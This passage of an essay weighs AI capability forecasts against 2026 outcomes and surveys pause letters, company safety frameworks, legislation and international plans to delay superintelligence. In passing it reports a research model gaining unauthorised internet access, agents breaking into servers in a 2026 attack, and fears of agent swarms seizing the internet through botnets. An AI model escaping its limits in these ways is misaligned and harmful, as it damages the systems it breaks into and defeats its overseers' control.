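| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents: 40% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | LEAP experts: 3.4 hours; superforecasters: 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents: $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
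| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Economic output and employment by late 2026 | Most forecasters: no large effect | No large effect |

These forecasters had different amounts of time and information, so the table can't be used to rank them. But it shows that their errors on AI's abilities and revenue were mostly in the same direction. LEAP's time-horizon forecasts were for more than seven months ahead, yet a model had nearly reached the predicted values before the survey closed.

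People worried about AI also underestimated it. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that by the end of the year the best model would succeed half the time at tasks that take a person 24 hours. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) called this forecast much too conservative, because a new model had already reached about 12 hours. She warned that the 12-hour estimate was rough, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours.

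AI companies' revenue grew faster than nearly everyone expected. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. Even *AI 2027* was too cautious about revenue. It had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's rate was about $65 billion. But the AI Futures Project estimated in July that overall progress was running at about 75% of the scenario's pace.

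A large percentage change on a benchmark can come from very few answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median LEAP expert expected a score of 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026, and did not expect 33% until the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025. But according to a note under the report, that meant solving five of fifteen problems, and earlier models had together solved three.

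### Where caution was right

The best support for skeptics comes from the economy, where Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on output or employment by now. Todd had written that most of the economy would "continue pretty much as normal for a while". People who accept rapid technical progress but expect it to change the world slowly can fairly count this as a success, although "for a while" is a vague deadline.

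*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) offers a possible explanation. It compares time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with figures on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Benchmark tasks are tidy and have clear ways to check the answer, while real research is messier. The forecasts in the table can therefore be right about METR's chart and still overstate what AI does in real work.

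Revenue is still evidence that AI is useful, because customers do not pay for benchmark scores. It is weaker evidence that the economy has changed, because a company can sell a lot of AI while its customers are still learning how to use it, and $100 billion is small compared with US economic output.

### What the researchers' survey can support

Forecasts about catastrophe itself come mainly from surveys. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a December 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. This is good evidence for Alexander's argument that AI companies did not invent the fear to sell their products.

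The survey is much weaker evidence that the fear is justified. The researchers' median date for AI solving a famous open mathematics problem was about 2054. Risk advocates can reply that the researchers' mistake was to expect too little of AI, so any danger may come sooner than they think. That is a fair inference about timing, but the mistake also shows that publishing AI research doesn't make people good at forecasting AI, and risk advocates who cite the survey are relying on the researchers' expertise as forecasters.

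Survey answers also shift with the year and the wording of the question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the median date for human-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. It also warns that people who are optimistic about AI may be more likely to work on it, and that rewording a question can change the dates substantially.

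The extinction estimates seem less sensitive to wording. AI Impacts, which ran the surveys, reports in its *FAQ* that researchers in 2023 answered four versions of the question, with a median of 5% on three and 10% on the other. It is therefore hard to tell whether researchers became more worried by 2024, because a median of at least 10% could reflect the version of the question rather than a change of mind. If the survey attracted unusually worried people, the results for all four versions would be too high.

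### Four famous misses

Todd found that company leaders were the main group that was too optimistic, and only slightly. He writes that when they said something would happen in six months, it tended to happen in six to eighteen. By contrast, the AI Forecast Ledger's website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had judged five well-known forecasts by August 2026 and marked four as missed, those of Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman. Five forecasts chosen for their fame can't establish anyone's success rate, and each verdict depends on the forecast's original wording.

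**Hinton on radiologists.** In 2016 Hinton said, "People should stop training radiologists now", because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. The Ledger judges the forecast by employment. The number of American radiologists rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and there is still a shortage. Hinton's advice was therefore bad, since following it would have made the shortage worse. But his forecast was about who would do the work better, which employment doesn't directly test, because a hospital may still need radiologists after a machine reads scans better than they do. The result was not obvious in 2016, so his confidence was a mistake by either test.

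Musk forecast that AI would be smarter than any one human by the end of 2025, and he later reissued the forecast for 2027 with a different criterion. The Ledger marks the first version as missed. That version can't have a Brier score because Musk gave no probability.

**Amodei on computer code.** In March 2025 Amodei said he expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months, or by September. The Ledger records the forecast as a miss. He didn't say whose code he meant, and the result could be very different for Anthropic than for the world's programmers as a whole. A company that already uses AI heavily might meet the forecast years before a bank does.

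The Ledger also records that AI agents did not join the workforce in 2025. In January of that year, Altman had written that they "may" do so and might noticeably change what companies produce. Almost any outcome would have been consistent with that statement, so the Ledger's verdict is harsh, but Altman gets no credit for accuracy either.

Todd's adjustment of six months to eighteen is a useful discount for the next such forecast, but it should not be used to count an old one as correct. Tripling Amodei's six months would extend his deadline to September 2026, and tripling the twenty months Musk gave himself in April 2024 would extend his to the spring of 2029.

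LEAP shows how to turn a claim into a question that can be scored. Altman has said that "ten-person, billion-dollar companies" would appear "pretty soon". LEAP asked when at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each report a valuation of $10 billion or more. The median expert put the chance at 5% by the end of 2027 and 50% by the end of 2032. LEAP's threshold is much higher than Altman's, so the result won't settle his claim, but it can be used to score LEAP's own forecast.

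The Ledger's one hit credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known risk advocates, with predicting an Olympiad gold medal by 2025, in a bet against Paul Christiano. But the bet shows only that Yudkowsky thought the result more likely than Christiano did. Christiano is also a risk advocate, and has spoken of a "50/50 chance of doom" soon after AI reaches human level, so the result does not favour either camp.

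### Why a good record on capability does not establish doom

Williams thinks the forecasting record on capabilities favours people who expect superintelligence soon over many of their critics. He contrasts the 2.3% chance that superforecasters gave for the Olympiad with Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario of AI up to 2026, which has held up surprisingly well. The comparison is uneven because the scenario is one person's success, picked out afterwards, while the 2.3% comes from a whole group. The broader results still support Williams, since the AI Digest respondents, LEAP and Todd mostly erred by underestimating progress.

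A forecast of AI catastrophe multiplies the chance that very capable AI arrives by some date by the chance that it then causes a catastrophe. Suppose one person puts these at 50% and 2%, for a total risk of 1%, and another puts them at 90% and 30%, for a total of 27%. If rapid progress persuades the first person to raise 50% to 90%, their total rises to only 1.8%, one-fifteenth of the other person's. The rest of the disagreement is about what capable AI would do and whether people could stop it, and a FrontierMath score provides almost no evidence about either.

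The spring 2026 LEAP survey shows that expecting AGI earlier need not make people more pessimistic about AI. Superforecasters' median date for AGI, if it arrives this century, was 2047, slightly earlier than the experts' 2050. Yet 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts. These answers do not rule out concern, since someone can expect a good result on balance and still worry about a small chance of disaster.

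Respondents to the AI Digest survey were good at predicting benchmarks but poor at predicting how the public would react. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and the figure was about 0.6%. This is another difficulty in forecasting a catastrophe, which would depend on how companies, governments and attackers react as well as on what models can do.

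The forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for biological and similar weapons from "medium" to "high", which it did. Epoch AI counts this as underestimating the danger. But OpenAI first gave a product that rating as a precaution, so it is less clear that the forecasters misjudged the danger itself.

Nobody knows how well forecasting skill carries over to unprecedented events. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million settled questions, in which forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were systematically biased in some of the areas with the gravest consequences. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now match the best people on ordinary questions, but researchers don't yet know how quickly their accuracy falls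 on unusual ones, such as what would follow if some other event happened first.

Waiting for the outcome won't settle the argument over extinction either. If humanity survives until 2100, the result will favour the superforecasters' 0.38% over the experts' 3% by only about 1.03 to 1. The same tournament also asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and the answer will separate the groups better. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, so a yes would favour the experts by nine to one. But it would be another result about capability, and it would depend on Bostrom's own idea of what AGI is.

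## How the shifts changed positions on regulation, pauses and treaties

Governments have to decide what to do about AI long before anyone can tell whether forecasts of catastrophe were right, but politicians and lobbyists use the forecasts anyway. Some argue for leaving AI companies alone when a predicted date passes without a catastrophe, while others argue for restraining them when a model passes a test earlier than predicted.

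### What the pause letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is an open letter dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. It asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Laboratories and outside experts were to use the pause to agree on safety rules that would make any system following them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". More than 31,000 people signed the letter.

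The open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" contains no dated prediction. It warns that AI "can pose profound risks to society and humanity" and asks whether people should risk losing control of civilisation. It proposed a six-month pause to allow time for safety work, so anyone who says it predicted disaster within six months has misread it.

The 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" argued that nobody should build more powerful systems without good reason to believe that the risks would be manageable. Laboratories built them anyway, and no catastrophe followed. That is some evidence that the letter was too cautious about the models that came just after GPT-4. It is weaker evidence about the models of 2026, because the letter called for more confidence as the possible effects of a system grew.

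Dario Amodei, who warned the Senate about biological weapons four months after the letter, thinks a pause "made little sense back then". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone very well, so safety researchers would have had little to study. He compares studying them to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a good objection to using the six months for safety research, but the letter also called for new regulators, auditors and liability rules, and work on those could have started without a dangerous model.

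### Lines that later models crossed

Other proposals from 2023 set a numerical threshold for training compute, such as the Future of Life Institute's 10²⁵ FLOP (basic arithmetical operations). Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about twice that, so the threshold was just below the best model of the time. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it.

The European Union adopted the same threshold in its AI Act in 2024. Companies whose models exceed it must test them for serious risks and report serious incidents, unless they can show that a model does not pose such risks. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, until Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. The years without a disaster are a much weaker argument against the European law, which lets companies train such models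 if they test and report, than against proposals for a ban.

The same amount of computation also produces more capable models over time. Epoch AI has estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer in 2026 could do with about 4 × 10²³ FLOP what took 10²⁵ in 2023. A regulator might therefore have good reason to lower a limit because small models have become more capable, or to raise it because large ones have proved safe.

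In 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it "will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The institute's 2023 proposal set the threshold at GPT-4. The new threshold is far higher, but the ban has no end date, whereas the 2023 pause could have ended after six months. The one-sentence statement does not mention the earlier letter or indicate whether the institute still thinks that training GPT-5 was a mistake.

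In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI above a certain level of capability. He suggested setting the threshold at models that could manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. When Senator Ted Cruz asked him in May 2025 about a European-style system of prior approval, Altman said that it would be "disastrous". Two months later OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent a precautionary "High" rating in biology, the kind of case for which Altman had proposed a licence in 2023.

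### Companies' rules for themselves

AI companies have also published safety frameworks that set thresholds for their own conduct. Anthropic's first, from September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its safeguards became inadequate for its models' abilities.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its 2023 commitment to pause. According to Time magazine, the new policy promised a delay only if Anthropic was leading the race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic announced and explained the change, so it openly withdrew a promise rather than quietly moving a goalpost. But its reason is weak, because it had competitors in 2023 too, and a promise to pause matters most when rivals carry on.

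OpenAI loosened its framework in April 2025. It stopped treating persuasion as a danger that could hold up a release, and said it would handle political manipulation through its rules for users. Persuasion had been one of Altman's two thresholds, and mass deception had been OpenAI's main fear about GPT-2. OpenAI also allowed itself to relax its safeguards if another company released a high-risk system without comparable protection, provided it said so publicly and judged that this would not meaningfully increase the danger.

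Competition had weakened AI companies' safety frameworks, but the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face led at least one company, OpenAI, to tighten its rules. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. In November its *Managing frontier AI risk* introduced safety cases, which are written arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. It also required a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

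### Sacks, from slow progress to product liability

In August 2025, David Sacks cited slow progress to dismiss warnings of a rapid take-off. That argument was much harder to make in September 2026, when he was co-chair of the president's council of science advisers. He now argued that companies have a basic duty to make their products safe and should slow down voluntarily if necessary. According to 凤凰网's report on his Bloomberg interview, he objected that Anthropic wanted an exemption from competition law in return, and said it felt like bargaining. He also told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), that fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

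Sacks did favour some rules. He supported transparency and auditing standards if the auditors were independent of the companies. He wanted product liability to discipline the industry and opposed a system of official approval (Constantin, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, 2026). When Amodei published a plan for legislation at the end of November, Sacks called it regulatory capture (AIAIAI.FYI, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*, 2026). He meant that established companies were trying to shape the rules in their own favour.

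His objection to the exemption is sound, because companies that agree to slow down together are also agreeing to compete less. Liability is a weaker answer to catastrophe, because a court can award damages only after the harm. Amodei fears an attack by AI agents that would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, more than most companies could pay. He wants both liability and regulation, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the passage saying so with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

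Sacks opposed an approval system when he thought progress was slow, and still opposed it when companies were warning that progress was too fast. These positions can be consistent, because he may have had several reasons for opposing it. But slow progress can't have been essential to his case if he could still make the case without it. It would help to know what evidence, if any, would persuade him that a government should be able to block a model.

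Others in Washington moved only a little. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported in mid-September that neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act. Trump dismissed fears of runaway AI in a series of posts that week. By the end of November, though, the White House had published an accord that, by Amodei's account, recommended measures similar to his proposal for outside evaluators inside AI companies. The White House had also taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

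### How the companies came to ask for a slowdown

The people building the models changed their views most. Altman had been a leading advocate of faster AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face attack was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He then said that companies might have to pace development to give society time to prepare.

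On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, AI company employees published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 had signed by the next day (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI down if that ever became necessary, whereas the 2023 letter had asked for an immediate pause. OpenAI responded that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (reprinted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

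That point came within seven weeks. On 12 September Amodei called for a slowdown, and the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Amodei had been asking for stricter rules all year:

| When | What Amodei asked for | His main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Laws requiring companies to be open about their safety practices | To learn more about the risks first |
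| June 2026 | Technical tests for leading models, as for aircraft | "The risks are clearly here" |
| September 2026 | A slower pace, with evaluators inside companies and coordination between them | AI was speeding up AI research; the Hugging Face attack |
| November 2026 | A law with waiting periods and power to block training | The same dangers, arriving faster |

He explained each step, and in a January 2026 essay he had already written that the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In the same essay he criticised the "doomerism" of 2023 and 2024 for language that resembled religion or science fiction. He had objected to exaggerated language and to a pause that he thought useless at the time, and he now cites two developments that had not happened then. Both points count against a possible accusation that he has become what he mocked.

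He also gave a new date by which people can judge him. In September he worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as badly behaved as those in the July attack, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That puts the deadline between March and September 2027. Like his forecast about biology, this one is about what AI could do, which evaluators could test on a sealed network.

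Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". Yet in June, Fortune (2026) had described Anthropic as urging an industry-wide pause, in a post by Jack Clark and Marina Favaro. In 2024, Clark had cited GPT-2 as a reason to be wary of a worldwide halt. If Fortune's description is right, Clark changed his mind, and Anthropic's founders disagreed about whether a pause was a good idea.

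The November plan, whose five parts Parekh summarises, would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Companies would have to assess risks whenever they start training a leading model or using it internally. Government or licensed testers could block training as well as release, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies. A company would wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one, and Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days. Companies could not train or deploy models past certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety.

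Anthropic adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and began moving over 100 more technical staff to safety and security work. Amodei called these measures experiments, so the company could end them without breaking a promise. Even so, Anthropic partly returned to what it had promised in 2023 and withdrawn in February. Its share price rose about 8% that morning, so investors do not seem to have considered the measures a large sacrifice.

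Altman and Greg Brockman, another OpenAI founder, published a memo the same day. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that they proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with companies proving their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Eighteen months earlier, Altman had called prior approval disastrous. The attack is an understandable reason for the change, but he would be easier to believe if he said his answer to Cruz had been wrong.

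### Doubts about the slowdown

Some critics think the companies' calls for a slowdown are insincere. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American in June that he did not consider Anthropic's appeal "a genuine call to slow down", and saw no chance that a slowdown would happen. His prediction was partly wrong, because Anthropic later delayed a training run by six weeks. But that is a short delay, and neither company had yet accepted oversight from anyone who could force it to stop.

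In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. He concludes that regulations should change what companies can profit from, and that the industry should not police itself. Amodei's November plan partly answers this by giving the state power to block training, but it does not address the suspicion that the leading company has the most to gain from a slowdown.

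Risk advocates also criticized the plan. Mowshowitz supported much of it but considered Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. He thinks a company that races to build superintelligence to set a good example draws others into the race. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals got a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

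The most practical objection to pacing is that few people agree on what it means. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, prefers pacing to a pause because he thinks a country that halts AI may have to resume later from a worse position. But he warns that without a definition, opponents will attack proposals nobody made and supporters will promise benefits that never appear. This would lead to new accusations of moving the goalposts, since no one could say whether a slowdown had been tried.

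### Delaying superintelligence to 2040

The AI Futures Project published a more detailed plan, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. It describes a world in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Without the agreement, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030. The group calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction", but readers may miss that distinction, as they missed the one between the most likely year and the median in *AI 2027*. They could conclude from the two titles that the group had pushed back its forecast of catastrophe by thirteen years.

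Daniel Kokotajlo told Axios, in *First look* (2026), that a delay would give society more time to prepare. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains how the delay would work. The two countries would control the supply of new AI chips, track down existing ones, and move them all into data centres that each side could inspect. The group thinks they could find 98.5% of the existing chips. The countries would then set a ceiling on AI capability and raise it together, pausing in the mid-2030s at about the level of the most gifted people. Those systems would work on alignment under heavy guard before anyone built something stronger.

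Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, also explains why the delay should not last much longer. Treaties break down, as the arms control agreements between the United States and Russia did. A country could use the 1.5% of chips it had hidden to build a dangerous AI, though the group estimates this would take more than a decade. As chips and algorithms improve, people may eventually be able to train such an AI on equipment too small for inspectors to find.

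Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that the plan could worsen the danger it is meant to reduce. The deal would hold back software from about 2030 while total computing power grew about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the deal collapsed in 2040, the countries would resume the race with about 10,000 times as much computing power. One answer is to restrict chips as well. A reader of the plan proposed this, and Kokotajlo's group listed it among the serious alternatives in the discussion, but it would give up much of the economic growth that the plan offers in return for the delay.

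Alexander writes that the plan would be unnecessary if AI were heading only for a few impressive inventions in the 2040s. In that case, he says, "I'm wrong about everything and none of this really matters". The concession is clear, but no one could use it to judge him for many years.

### What skeptics propose instead

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-developed alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compared AI to electricity and the internet, and expected it to change the world over decades because people and organisations adopt technology slowly. They opposed limits on who may build powerful AI because they thought such limits were hard to enforce and left society dependent on a few companies. They preferred to make society more resilient to attacks and accidents. For example, they would counter machine-written phishing by improving email filters and other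 defences that work whoever wrote the message.

By November 2026, they had become more impressed by AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, written with Rishi Bommasani, they called it transformative, expected its abilities to keep improving quickly and took seriously the possibility that AI would automate AI research. They still argued that human and organisational change would determine how quickly its effects were felt, and called resilience the most neglected defence. The revision is fair because their proposal had relied more on slow adoption than on slow technical progress, and the economic figures for 2026 still supported their view.

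Building resilience takes time, however, and fast progress leaves less of it. Anthropic withheld Mythos for months, which gave programmers time to repair software flaws. The delay made software more resilient, so the two approaches can support each other. Resilience also offers little help against a disaster from which nobody recovers, which is what worries risk advocates most.

Steven Pinker has long supported making AI safe without accepting predictions that it will cause a catastrophe. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he described AI as a technology that engineers develop gradually, test before use and keep adjusting for safety. He could support most of Amodei's testing rules on those grounds. He would find it harder to support a treaty to delay superintelligence, because he doubts that the term refers to anything real.

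Another group wants laws against the harm that AI does now. The pause letter cited the "stochastic parrots" paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their colleagues as evidence of the risks. They replied with a statement rejecting the letter's talk of powerful digital minds. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and be accountable for what their systems do, and they wanted protection for workers the industry exploits. These demands don't depend on when AGI arrives, so fast progress does not weaken the case for them. But an agent breaking into another company's servers is also a present harm, and a law that assumes programs only string words together might not cover it.

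### A date, a measurement or neither

A legislator who doesn't know when dangerous AI will arrive can write a rule that starts or ends on a fixed date, takes effect when a measurement reaches a set level, or applies regardless of forecasts.

| Design | Example | If the forecast slips | If a model passes the test early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Six-month pause | The rule may end before the danger begins, or restrict harmless models | Nothing changes until the date |
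| Measured trigger | Capability thresholds | The costly part does not apply yet | The rule applies at once, if the test is a good one |
| No dependence on timing | Incident reports, liability | The rule still works | The rule still works but may not stop the model |

Forecasts of AGI have changed too much to determine when a law should take effect. A law timed to the median date Eli Lifland gave in January 2026 could have taken effect seven years too late, judging by his forecast that November. A law timed to the title of *AI 2027* could easily have come too soon, and a harmless first year would have helped those who wanted to repeal it. Fixed dates work better for things officials control, such as when a regulator must publish its tests or review a threshold.

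A rule that takes effect when a model reaches a measured threshold avoids the need to forecast, but it depends entirely on the measurement. If a law had applied to any model that scored 90% on ARC-AGI-3, the maker of GPT-6 Astra could have argued that the law did not cover the model, because it reached that score in the adapted set-up but not in the standard one. A law that copied Anthropic's 2025 threshold for biology would have covered no model at all, because the control group in that trial did too well for any model to reach the threshold.

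Several proposals put off the hard work of defining and measuring thresholds. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's proposal of that summer explained in detail how federal law should override state law, but said much less about thresholds, measurement and who would do the assessing. Amodei's waiting period applies to a "significantly more capable" model, a phrase that also needs a definition. He has praised OpenAI's use of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but a regulator would still have to show that it tracks the abilities that make a model dangerous.

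Whoever writes the trigger should therefore specify the test set-up as well as the score, and let outsiders run the test, because a company testing its own model has a reason to choose the set-up in which the model does worst. They should also say in advance who may change the threshold and on what evidence. The European Commission, for example, has the power to change the 10²⁵ limit. A change made this way would not be moving the goalposts, because everyone would know the procedure beforehand.

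California, New York and Illinois have mostly chosen rules that do not depend on predicting when AGI will arrive. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes their laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. The laws use size to decide which companies must comply, but the duties make sense whether AGI comes in 2027 or 2047. Ziosi argues in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that how California carries out its law will matter well beyond the state. New European liability rules, which apply from 9 December 2026, also do not depend on AGI's timing.

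Such rules also have gaps. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the European duty to report serious incidents depends on how one reads a definition. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service for sharing code, and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about the June breach of Australia's health portal. Even a perfect reporting rule informs officials only after something has gone wrong. That is acceptable if small accidents come before large ones, as they did in 2026, but nobody can guarantee that they always will.

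The sensible choice depends on how much harm a rule does if the warning turns out to be false. Reports and audits do so little harm that governments can require them now. Blocking a training run does more, so a government should do it only when a model reaches a measured threshold. A skeptic who is sure that no model will reach it has little reason to object, because they expect the restriction never to take effect, though they would still pay for the testing.

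### Agreements between countries

The same choice arises in international talks, where a broken promise is harder to punish. On 23 November 2026, UN secretary-general António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. According to Al Jazeera, he wanted countries to agree on that oversight by late 2027. Because this deadline is for reaching an agreement, missing it would let critics say that the UN failed but wouldn't show that its warning about AI was false.

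Six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The text sets no deadline, and The Next Web reported that it sets no common limits on risk. Incident alerts are useful under any forecast, but each signatory can decide when outside testing is appropriate, so it would be difficult to show that anyone had broken that promise.

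On the day Anthropic and OpenAI published their proposals, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for international action. VandeHei and Allen treat the three statements as a joint plea for strict limits. But company leaders cannot sign a treaty, and the two governments that matter most were still only at the stage of a hotline.

Plan A's moving ceiling would limit AI in the United States and China according to its measured capability. Its great advantage is that the two countries would not have to agree on when superintelligence will arrive, or even on whether it is possible. They would have to agree on how to measure capability and let each other's inspectors into their data centres. Alexander estimates that the technology for checking what the chips are doing needs another one or two years of work. Under the AI Futures Project's latest forecast,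 AI could surpass the best human researchers before that work is finished. Slower forecasts leave plenty of time, and the inspection equipment would be worth having in either case.
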